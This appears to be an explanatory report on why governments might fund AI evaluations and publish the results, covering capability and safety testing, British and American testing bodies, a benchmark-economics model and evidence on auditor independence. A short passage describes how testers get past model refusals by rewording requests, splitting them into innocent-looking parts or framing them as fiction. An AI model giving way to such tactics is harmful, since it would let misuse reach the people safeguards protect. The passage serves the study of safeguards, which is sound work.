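# Public funding of AI evaluations and the case for publishing the results

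## What AI evaluations are and what the proposal asks of governments

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI model, the trained program underneath a product such as a chatbot. Testers give the model questions or tasks, record what it does and score the results. Developers, the companies that build and release models, run many of these tests themselves. Since 2023, Britain and the United States have also had public bodies that test frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Supporters of this work want governments to fund it long term and publish the results, so that officials, buyers and the public do not have to rely on what developers report about their own products.

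### Capability and safety evaluations

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. One common format is "capture the flag". Testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a computer system and ask the model to retrieve it, usually by finding and exploiting a weakness in the system. Software around the model gives it tools and lets it recover from errors, so it can work through many steps without help. Because the model either returns the flag or fails to, a program can score the attempt. The AI Security Institute is Britain's public testing body. Its account of its first year, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, reports that the institute used the format extensively because testers can adapt it to different skills and levels of difficulty.

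A safety evaluation measures whether a model behaves as intended and whether its safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters, prevent misuse. In a simple case, a tester asks for help with a crime and the model refuses. The tester then rewords the request, splits it into innocent-looking parts or presents it as fiction, and counts how many attempts succeed. The British institute gives part of this work to experts in the relevant field. Some test fixed steps of a particular crime, while others start from a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and see how far the model will go.

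The two kinds of test measure different things, so a result on one reveals little about the other. A model that refuses to explain how to break into a server may still be able to do it. Evaluators who want to know what a model can do therefore sometimes have to defeat its safeguards first, as the institute does. The combination matters for policy because missing safeguards are a much more serious worry in a model that can attack a hospital's network than in a weak model.

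Three groups run evaluations. Developers test models during training and before release, and report some of the results in a system card, a document describing the model. Third-party evaluators are outside both the developer and the government, whoever pays for their work. Government evaluators are public bodies that test models themselves. The British institute counts state bodies as third parties, but it also gives a reason to distinguish them, which is that they can draw on national security expertise. Working out how a model might help an attacker often takes highly sensitive information about methods and the people likely to use them, which university groups and private firms seldom have.

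None of these testers can certify a model as safe. The institute considers the science too immature for that and describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot of one system's capabilities and vulnerabilities.

### The information gap

A developer learns a model's test results before anyone else and chooses which to report. Suppose a company runs twenty tests on a new model and three go badly. It may fix the problems and report all twenty, or it may report only the other seventeen. In the second case, readers of the system card cannot tell whether a missing test went badly or was never run, so they can get a mistaken picture of the model even if every published result is accurate.

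Outside testers narrow this gap only as far as the developer lets them. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have promoted the work of independent evaluation firms. But their companies can limit those firms' access or do without their evaluations, as the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* noted in November 2026. The article contrasts this with car safety in the United States, where a federal agency crashes the cars itself, analyzes the data and shares it with the public. A month earlier, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit policy group, similarly objected to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence.

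### The 2021 proposal

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) made an early and detailed case for public measurement of AI. Jess Whittlestone worked at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark at Anthropic, an AI developer. They wrote before chatbots were widely used, and were concerned about facial recognition, faked video, biased software and recommendation systems that radicalize viewers. They observed that governments use inflation figures to steer the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but learn about AI mostly by convening experts, which is slow and haphazard. They proposed that governments build a permanent capacity to measure and monitor AI.

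In the proposal, measurement means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring means repeating those measurements over time to detect changes. A single test can show how well a program attacks other software. If repeated tests show that attacking programs are improving faster than defensive ones, a government can put money into defense.

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to monitor two things. One was whether systems already in use treat groups of people differently, work reliably in unfamiliar conditions or could be used to cause harm. Their model case was Gender Shades, a 2018 project by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which showed that commercial computer vision systems worked better for some genders and skin types than for others. IBM responded by updating its systems. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US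 government's measurement agency, tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems. NIST found significant demographic disparities and produced 1,200 additional pages of technical analysis.

Both audits tested systems at a single point in time. Developers keep updating their systems with new data, so a system that passes this year may fail next year, and the authors wanted continuous results. They also pointed out that Gender Shades had built on a dataset and a method that NIST had developed earlier, so public spending on measurement had made an outside audit possible years later. They argued that governments should pay for new measures where no good ones exist, for instance by commissioning recordings of regional accents to find out which speakers speech recognition serves badly.

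Under the proposal, governments would also monitor AI capabilities that have not yet reached the market, which involves much more than testing individual models. They would count research papers to see which fields attract attention, follow scores on standard tests, and track the computing power, data and money that go into new systems. They would also study areas of special interest closely, such as medical diagnosis, where Britain's health service holds valuable data, and software that matches images of the same pedestrian from different cameras. The proposal identifies robotics as a field with poor measures, because physical trials are expensive and laboratories differ too much for easy comparison.

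A government could buy much of this from consultants or universities, but Whittlestone and Clark wanted it to keep the core of the work in-house. Staff inside government would focus the work on decisions that policymakers face, and they would build technical skill in the public sector that other departments could call on. The government could also reuse the infrastructure for new purposes and would depend less on outsiders. For example, a ministry that commissions a report on facial recognition gets one report, but if it keeps the test data and the people who know how to use them, it can test next year's systems too.

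Under the proposal, contractors and grant-holders would still have plenty to do, especially where the work needs deeper technical expertise. For example, a government could define the task of judging progress in image generation from the latest research papers, then hand it to researchers. The government would have to set the objectives and keep control of the aggregated datasets, search tools and indexes, giving outsiders access where they need it. European law was about to require assessments of high-risk AI systems, and the proposal warned that without active government involvement, industry would capture the standards and "mark their own work".

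They also wrote that the plan could most likely fail through a government setting up a measurement body with weak links to the officials who make decisions, and so producing findings nobody could use. They advised starting with small pilots, each tied to a department with a clear need.

The paper ends with three predictions of what would happen if governments did not act:

- Companies would exploit the lack of measurement to deploy AI with negative externalities, which are costs that fall on people other than the buyer and the seller, and governments would lack the tools to respond.
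- The gap in knowledge between government and industry would widen until a release took policymakers by surprise, and they would then make hurried and ill-informed law.
- Other interests would fill the gap, most likely companies paying for measurement schemes that suited narrow commercial ends.

Events in 2026 somewhat resemble the forecast that governments would be surprised. In April Anthropic limited the release of a model, Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit flaws in software. According to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the announcement alarmed Washington and helped persuade an administration that had favored minimal regulation to adopt some safety measures. The White House's response appears rushed: it drafted an order on testing, called off the signing in May, cut the proposed review period from 90 days to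 30 and issued the order on June 2. But the executive order relied on companies' cooperation, and the United States already had its own testing body, so the episode does not fit a prediction about governments that had done nothing. If anything, it suggests that having an evaluator does not by itself prevent a government from being surprised. Developers' enthusiasm for outside evaluation firms partly supports the third prediction, but it does not prove that those firms serve commercial ends.

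### From a customer's access to pre-release access

Whittlestone and Clark asked very little of developers. They explained in a footnote that governments would analyze what is commercially available, with the information a standard customer could expect, and would not seek privileged access to companies' intellectual property.

Government evaluators now seek pre-release access, which is permission to use a model before the public can. A tester with a customer's account can start work only when everyone else does, including anyone who means harm. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters, and the developer cannot recall those copies if testers find a danger after release. The British institute regards testing before release as a "step change" for this reason, and continues to test models after release.

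Evaluators have less independence when they test models before release. An evaluator with an ordinary account can test any model on sale, largely as it chooses. To test a model that is still inside the company, it needs the developer's consent, unless a law compels the developer to cooperate, and the developer can attach terms to that consent. The 2021 plan largely avoided this problem because its requests were more modest.

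### Paying for tests and publishing the results

The proposal is that governments should fund AI evaluations and that the results should be public. Whittlestone and Clark's paper combines the two in a public ranking. A government that had measured the fairness of AI systems could publish an index of them, much as the Energy Star program does for the energy efficiency of appliances. Buyers would learn more about the products, companies would compete for the top places, and a firm with a harmful system would expect bad publicity. All of this requires publishing the results. Other uses in the same paper, such as early warning and choosing which research to fund, would work even if only officials saw the results, and Whittlestone and Clark expected some security monitoring to rely on classified data.

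Either claim can hold without the other. A ministry might pay a team to test whether a new model can break into hospital networks. If the team finds that it can, the ministry could quietly warn the hospitals and the developer but keep the report secret. The public funding would have been useful even though the public learned nothing. Alternatively, the developer could hire a private firm to run the same test, then post the full report online, which would inform the public without using taxpayers' money.

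Some existing arrangements come close to having public funding or publication without the other. Developers pay for the tests whose results appear in system cards. The American testing body was still funded, but the Associated Press found that by November 2026 it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform. The White House completed its rules for voluntary testing in August 2026 but withheld them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

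The two claims also need different evidence. Whether governments should pay for evaluations depends on how much testing private money would buy and how far anyone could trust that testing. Whether the results should be published depends on what buyers, rivals, legislators and attackers would do with them. Someone could reasonably want a well-funded public tester that keeps its most dangerous findings secret, or a law that makes developers publish their own results and leaves the state out of testing.

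### The British and American evaluators

Britain founded its testing body in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025. It is widely known as AISI, or as UK AISI to distinguish it from its American counterpart. The institute, which describes itself as a research organization in the heart of government, tests models before and after release and studies how to strengthen safeguards and keep AI systems under human control. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the prime minister broke up that department and moved the institute to the center of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The institute does not license models, and developers do not need its approval to release them. When ministers announced new defenses against AI threats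 in October 2026, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the package held no new regulatory power and "no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) reported that days later the government tabled a clause for a cybersecurity bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, which would still fall short of a licensing scheme.

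The American body also dates from 2023, when President Joe Biden created the US AI Safety Institute by executive order within NIST, part of the Commerce Department. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on returning to office in 2025 but kept the institute, and in June of that year Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* quotes Lutnick's complaint that national security had been a pretext for "censorship and regulations". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the main role as "more or less the same". By November 2026 the name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump's preferred term for AI. The list of duties on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards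 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is nearly word for word the list of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The center makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and assesses foreign models. Unusually for a testing body, it also has the job of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

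CAISSI has no licensing power either, and binding rules would have to come from Congress. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House order Trump signed in June, opens by refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It asks developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, but rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as Prairie Public reported.

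## The argument that private funding produces too little measurement

The British and US governments already fund some AI testing. Companies and philanthropists also fund a good deal of it, so advocates of public funding have to explain why private money would not pay for enough. They usually argue that published test results are a public good, meaning that many people can use them at once and it is hard to charge for them, so markets tend to supply too few of them.

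### Who gains from a published result

Suppose a testing firm finds that a popular coding assistant leaves a security hole in one program out of ten, and publishes the finding. Software companies can switch to a safer assistant. The developer's rivals learn what to check in their own products, and regulators learn where to look. Even bank customers who have never heard of the tool benefit if their bank's programmers stop using it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluation as shared infrastructure of this kind. Developers use it to judge themselves, customers to choose products, funders to allocate money and regulators to decide when to step in. Buyers depend on it heavily because they cannot check many of a model's qualities directly.

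The firm that paid for the test collects little of this benefit. Once the finding is public, anyone can read it for free, and one person reading it doesn't leave less for anyone else. The firm could sell the report to subscribers instead, but then the bank's customers and most small buyers would never see it. The argument therefore applies to published results, since a confidential report that a company commissions for itself is closer to an ordinary product.

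If both premises hold, private firms will spend too little on tests, though they may still spend a lot. A firm stops paying for tests when another dollar would bring it less than a dollar in return, even if that dollar would bring five dollars' worth of benefit to everyone else.

### The model in *The Benchmark Ceiling*

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put this argument into equations. Their subject is benchmarks, the standard tests that people use to compare AI models. They write a model's score, s, as

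s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here q is the model's true quality, which the public cannot see. The term ξ is systematic error, such as score inflation from contamination (test questions or answers in the model's training data). The term ε is random noise, and B is the benchmark's validity, which depends on how well its questions distinguish the best models from one another. Because B divides the noise, halving B doubles the typical random error in a score.

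Validity costs money, since someone has to recruit experts, write questions, check them and look for contamination. Call the investment I and its cost C(I), and let V(B) be the value to society of a benchmark with validity B. A planner who cared about everyone would keep investing until the last unit brought exactly as much value as it cost:

V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

The left side multiplies the validity that one more unit of investment buys by what society gains from that validity. The right side is the cost of the unit. A private producer does the same sum but captures only a share of the value, α, which lies between 0 and 1. It stops where

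α × V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

Each extra unit of validity is worth less than the one before, so V′(B) falls as B rises. A producer with a small share can justify spending only while V′(B) is high, so it stops at a low B.

For example, if V(B) is 20√B million dollars and each unit of validity costs $1 million, society gains 10/√B million dollars from one more unit, which equals the cost when B = 100. Society then gets $200 million of value for $100 million. A producer that captures a quarter of the value gains only 2.5/√B million dollars from one more unit, so it stops at B = 6.25, where random error in the scores is sixteen times as large as at the optimum. The producer takes in $12.5 million after spending $6.25 million, whereas at B = 100 it would lose $50 million.

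| Share of the value the producer captures | Validity at which it stops | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | $100 million |
| One half | 25 | $75 million |
| One quarter | 6.25 | $43.75 million |
| One twentieth | 0.25 | $9.75 million |

These numbers are invented, and the size of the shortfall depends on the curves. Esposito and Zhang assume that each further unit of investment costs more than the last. If the total cost is B²/200 instead of B, the social optimum is still 100, but the producer with a quarter share stops at about 40, which is a much smaller shortfall.

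No one knows what α is for AI benchmarks either. Esposito and Zhang leave that question for later research, and their proof that private producers invest too little depends on their assumption that α is below 1. That assumption is plausible for most published tests, but it can fail. A developer that tops a famous ranking takes customers from its rivals, and those sales may be worth more to the developer than the ranking is worth to society. In that case, the developer would spend too much on the benchmark. Esposito and Zhang allow for something like this when they predict too few independent tests and too many that favor the companies that made them.

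### Why tests wear out

A benchmark loses validity as models improve, even if its questions stay the same. In Esposito and Zhang's equations, a question contributes most to validity when its difficulty matches the ability of the best current models. A question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, cannot help rank them. Contamination reduces a question's contribution further. Suppose the best models once scored 60 out of 100 on a test and weaker ones scored 40. If every model tested two years later scores 97 or 98, the remaining errors may reflect a few badly worded questions more than any difference between the models.

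SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, lasted about eighteen months before models passed the human score. Tests are still replaced often. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, released a new version of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. The company kept four tests unchanged from the previous version, upgraded three, added two and dropped three others. One upgrade removed questions that models had mastered or that were already public. Tests with secret questions or answers now make up 60% of the index. Secrecy slows contamination, but it doesn't stop models from mastering a test.

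Easy questions are cheap to replace because many people can write them, but Esposito and Zhang argue that hard ones need someone who knows a field at its highest level, understands how current models fail and can settle on an answer that other experts will accept. Ten thousand ordinary question-writers could not replace a hundred such people. The cost of a useful question therefore rises as models improve, and Esposito and Zhang assume that it rises at an increasing rate.

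The evidence is pay data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who on average earned 15 to 25 percent more per hour on the platform than in their main jobs. This premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after adjustments for field, credentials and experience.

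micro1 has an interest in the conclusion. Esposito is its chief economist, according to the company's page for Esposito and Zhang's paper. The company sells "frontier evaluations" to AI laboratories, and investors valued it at $500 million in September 2025 (Gülen, 2025, *AI data startup Micro1 raises $35 million at a $500 million valuation*). *The Benchmark Ceiling* recommends that public institutes recruit elite evaluators and pay them well, which could bring business to companies like micro1. Ali Ansari, micro1's founder and chief executive, also wrote a companion paper with Esposito and colleagues, *No Last Mile* (2026), which argues that AI will go on needing human-made data.

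The public-good argument needs only a value of α below 1, so it does not depend on the pay data. The claim about rising costs does depend on those data, which support it only in part. Higher pay for harder tasks suggests that the skill is scarce, but it does not show how many hours a hard question takes or whether the cost will rise faster and faster as AI improves. Test builders can also take difficult tasks from real work instead of inventing them. FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test in the new index, draws its 132 tasks from existing open-source projects, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. Somebody still has to work out what a good solution looks like, since the test grades whether a project's maintainers would accept the change.

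### What evaluations cost to run and build

Question-and-answer tests are fairly cheap to run, and researchers can often shrink them. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one group cut MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Tests of agents, models that use tools to carry out long tasks, are harder to shrink. A single task can take hundreds of steps, and the best shortcuts reduce the total cost only by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

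Recent figures for agents vary widely:

- *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent through eight benchmarks at about $800.
- One pass of a single software-engineering benchmark cost more than $2,200 on the most expensive of three frontier models in *EarlyEval* (2026).
- A run of the whole Artificial Analysis index cost $9,940 on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, and half that on Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*.
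- PaperBench, which asks an agent to reproduce 20 research papers from scratch, costs about $9,500 per agent, by Hugging Face's count.

A single run can also be misleading. On one customer service test, an agent's success rate fell from 60% on one attempt to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all of eight attempts. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking, spent about $40,000 to run nine models once through nine benchmarks, and Hugging Face estimates that eight runs of each would cost about $320,000.

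Waiting for prices to fall does not help testers who must examine the newest models. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. But the cost of running frontier models rose three- to eighteenfold a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning for each answer.

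These sums are affordable for a government or a leading developer but large for a university group. Fifty runs of the Artificial Analysis index at Fable 5's price, for example, would cost about $500,000. Hugging Face warns that testing will become concentrated in the companies that build the models unless someone subsidizes outsiders. Research grants or free computing time could solve that problem, so running costs alone do not justify a government laboratory.

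Figures for building a test are much scarcer, though expert time is clearly a large part of the cost. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, built RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks with a limit of eight hours each. To learn how well people do on them, it collected 71 attempts by experts, which could have taken up to 568 hours in total. Harder tasks make this comparison more expensive even at the same hourly pay. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has asked for tests that would take world-class experts days or more. At three eight-hour days per attempt, 71 attempts would take about 1,700 hours.

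### Private money that already pays for tests

Developers cannot tell whether a new model is better than the last without measuring it, so they would pay for many evaluations even if outsiders learned nothing from them. They also pay outsiders to build evaluations. In 2024 Anthropic's *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* offered to fund other organizations to do this, including for tests of whether models can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, because demand was "outpacing the supply". OpenAI built PaperBench, along with a cheaper version for groups that could not afford the full one. There is also a commercial market. Artificial Analysis reported in *Opus 5* (2026) that it had evaluated one of Anthropic's models before the model's release in July 2026, and it has built its own benchmarks.

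Private funding probably doesn't produce too little measurement of every kind, because companies have good reason to measure what customers will pay for. Artificial Analysis's index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. But none of the nine tests in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* measures whether a model's safeguards stop criminals from using it. Most of the people harmed by such misuse would be neither the company's readers nor the developer's customers. Developers do test these safeguards, but they choose which results to release.

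Private testing is also repetitive. Hugging Face describes a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist who each pay to run much the same test, because none of them publishes records detailed enough for the others to use. Esposito and Zhang similarly see companies separately solving the same evaluation problem, at great total expense. Private spending could therefore be high while public knowledge remains poor. Testers could reduce this repetition by publishing their detailed results in a common format, which would cost far less than a new testing program. The repetition is therefore a better argument for publishing results than for public funding.

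Donors can pay for tests without expecting a return, and they have already funded some of the tests that government evaluators use. In November 2023 Coefficient Giving invited proposals for tests of AI agents. British and American government testers later used two of the tests it funded, LAB-Bench for biology research and Cybench for hacking, on models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

But donors choose their subjects and can stop giving. In a later call, Coefficient Giving limited its funding for new benchmarks to agent capabilities relevant to global catastrophic risks, so a researcher who wanted to test whether medical chatbots give worse advice in Welsh would have had to look elsewhere. The earlier program went on hiatus. Its tests also quickly began to lose their usefulness as models improved, and one of Anthropic's models soon matched or beat human experts in two of LAB-Bench's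 five categories. Such tests need replacing, but a donor who pays for one has no obligation to pay for its replacement.

A government could instead make the industry pay through a levy, which would answer the complaint that taxpayers should not pay for testing a profitable industry's products. Suppose first that funding is voluntary and that five developers each capture a twentieth of a benchmark's value, as in the last row of the table. If each hopes that the others will pay, spending stops at $250,000. If they pool their money and act together, they capture a quarter of the value and spend $6.25 million, but they still ignore the three-quarters that goes to buyers, regulators and bystanders. A levy could raise the full $100 million, but only if a public authority decided how much testing to buy.

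### Where governments may fall short as well

Unlike the planner in the equations, real governments do not count everyone's benefit. Voters rarely notice a test that nobody ran, so a testing budget is easy to cut. Each government also answers only to its own country. If Britain pays for a benchmark that buyers in forty countries use, British taxpayers capture only part of its value, so their government has the same reason as a private producer to spend too little on measurement. According to a Hugging Face article, AI safety institutes are among the testers that run out of money before they run out of technical ability. The article also reports that the British institute has run agent tests with millions of steps, so the problem is not equally bad everywhere.

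Public money can also replace private money instead of adding to it. In the worked example, the private producer will pay for validity up to 6.25. If the government pays for that much, the producer can spend nothing, and the public has bought what it would have received anyway. If the government pays for 20, validity rises by 13.75. Free official rankings could similarly drive companies that sell rankings out of business.

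A public tester also has to compete for scarce staff. NTIA, an agency in the US Commerce Department, asked companies and other groups about oversight of AI and reported the answers in *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024). Respondents warned that too few people were qualified to evaluate AI systems. Anthropic said that people skilled in red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) worked mostly inside private AI laboratories. If a government hires them away without training more, the total amount of testing may hardly change.

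NTIA favored giving independent testers more federal support, such as data, computing power, research funding and help with access to models. It also wanted the government to build its own capacity as a backstop. Support for independent testers is less likely to displace private work because private testers can use it. One example is Inspect, the British institute's free software for running evaluations, which Coefficient Giving encouraged its applicants to use and Anthropic recommended in its own funding program. Esposito and Zhang want governments to go further and maintain the tests themselves, through publicly funded institutes modeled on NIST.

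A government that ranked coding assistants would mostly duplicate work that companies already pay for. Governments would add more by testing AI products for harms to people who never bought them, since few customers will pay for those tests and a developer may prefer not to publish the results.

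## How the source of payment affects an evaluator's independence

Even where private money pays for plenty of tests, readers have to decide whether to believe the results. A tester chosen and paid by a developer knows that the developer can hire someone else after a bad report.

The source of payment can affect an evaluator's judgment even when nobody offers a bribe. Suppose a small firm earns half its income from testing one developer's models, and its contract is up for renewal in the spring. It finds that a new model's safeguards give way, but only after 40 attempts. The firm could defensibly write that the safeguards are weak or that they withstood considerable effort. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that testers who need steady business from developers have a reason to produce favorable assessments.

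Fees are only one such tie. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that testers may own shares in a developer, especially if they used to work there, or may hope to work there later. As a warning, they cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud. A single case cannot show how often auditors skew their reports, but a field experiment in India measured this.

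### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's smoke and wastewater, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The factory hires and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different arrangement.

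The old system already had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

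The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them to follow new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
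- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of factories under the old rules, where auditors had no warning of possible backchecks. These auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne dust, they reported 73% of readings as just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it. The backchecks found only 19% of readings in that range and 59% above the limit.

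The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to around 5%. Some auditing firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. It was also incomplete, since auditors under the new rules still reported suspiciously many dust readings just below the limit.

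About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. The dirtiest factories accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely cut off the electricity of a factory slightly over the limit or threatened to close it, but usually did one or the other when pollution exceeded ten times the limit. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules also make the estimate larger. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had reason to think those readings were genuine.

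### What public money would and would not supply

The Gujarat trial tested four changes as a package, so it can't show what central payment would have achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues doubt it would have achieved much. If factories still chose their own auditors, they could look for lenient ones, and auditors could profit from a reputation for leniency. Higher pay without backchecks would have given auditors more money for the same false reports. When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, reported pollution at the factories under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, which offers a little evidence about the bonus's own effect. This comparison is weaker than the main results because the researchers did not randomize the bonus separately.

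Public funding by itself makes only one of the four changes, which is that someone other than the tested company pays the evaluator. If a government pays for AI evaluations but lets each developer choose from a list of approved firms, a firm that wants more work still has to please developers.

An in-house government evaluator is more independent in this respect, because the developer doesn't choose it from a list. But a developer that controls access to an unreleased model can still favor some testers, for example by giving a lenient one six weeks with the model and a demanding one three days. Random assignment worked in Gujarat because the rules required factories to accept their assigned auditors.

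Neither kind of public funding brings backchecks or pay for accuracy. Government testers normally earn the same salary whether or not another team could reproduce their findings. Backchecks would also be harder to arrange for AI than for chimneys. Two teams sampling the same smoke should get similar numbers, but if one team is more skilled at attacking safeguards, the two may get very different results from the same model. A second team could still expose invented or selectively reported results by rerunning the first team's recorded tests on the same version of the model, but this wouldn't reveal whether the original tests were too easy.

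### Who pays, who picks the tester and who owns the results

A government that wants to fund independent tests can run the tests itself, hire or fund outsiders, or rely on a research center it supports for many years. Developers could also pool their money and let someone else choose the testers.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who picks the tester | Who usually owns the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house government evaluator | Taxpayers | The government, which uses its own staff | The government, subject to its agreement with the developer |
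| Government contract or grant | Taxpayers | The agency awarding the money | The agency under many contracts, the recipient under most grants |
| Federally funded research center | Taxpayers, through a sponsoring agency | The sponsoring agency | The sponsor or the center, depending on their agreement |
| Pooled industry fund | Developers together | The fund's managers | Whoever the fund's rules name |

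Ownership of the results determines who can publish them. A grant-holder with the right to publish can release findings that embarrass both the developer and the ministry that funded the work, while a contractor may have to hand over its report and keep the findings confidential.

**In-house testing.** Thurnherr and colleagues credit government bodies with independence from developers, better security and access to classified information. The drawbacks are that government testing is expensive and does nothing to strengthen testers outside government. Their paper, from the Oxford Martin School, is mainly about who should write tests, but they consider the line between writing and running a test blurry, since interpreting a result can require detailed knowledge of how the test was made. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who wants mandatory reviews of powerful models, argued in November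 2026 that outside organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government testing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The argument about clearances is limited, since much of the work on biological risk requires none, according to Thurnherr and colleagues. For example, a test might measure how well a model can troubleshoot ordinary laboratory methods.

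Under a contract, specialists can work alongside government staff, who see how the test is built. Grants give outsiders more freedom to experiment and to repeat one another's work, but the government learns less about how they built their tests. Thurnherr and colleagues put grants from public bodies and grants from AI companies in the same category. That makes sense if the aim is to get more tests written, but whether the money is public or comes from AI companies matters most for independence. Even a public grant may not make an evaluator independent. A firm that gets a third of its income from the government and the rest from developers still can't afford to lose the developers' business.

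A federally funded research and development center is a laboratory that an outside organization runs under a long-term agreement with a US government agency. The best known is probably the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology manages for NASA. These centers can pay staff more than the civil service does, and they usually can't take much outside work.

Under the White House's June 2026 order on AI testing, the director of the National Security Agency helps set the secret threshold for dangerous hacking abilities and also decides which models reach it, so no qualified outsider is in a position to catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists proposed in October 2026 that the Defense Department bring in existing centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess frontier models under the order. These centers take no money from the developers they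 would assess, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. Government agencies would still make the final decision, so they could overrule an assessor, and in a classified process the public might never learn of the disagreement.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* calls for a new center under the Commerce Department. Its strongest argument concerns hiring. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the maximum salary for most government workers, and senior researchers can earn five times as much. A small version of the laboratory would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. As a guide to the full version's size, the proposal cites Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a $130 million budget. Recent centers have taken about 18 months to set up.

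The proposed laboratory would also help sell American AI abroad. If its testers found a serious flaw in a popular American model while their colleagues were promoting it to foreign buyers, the director would have to choose which job came first. Even a center with no sales role depends on its sponsor, which renews its contract and sets its goals. The Energy Department tightened its oversight of its own centers after criticism of how it managed them, and then faced complaints of micromanagement.

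Koivula and Tlaie want leading developers to pay a share of their capital spending on AI, for instance 0.05%, into a pooled fund. At that rate, each top company would have contributed between $10 million and $50 million in 2025. A nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the testers. Testers would have to rotate between developers after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

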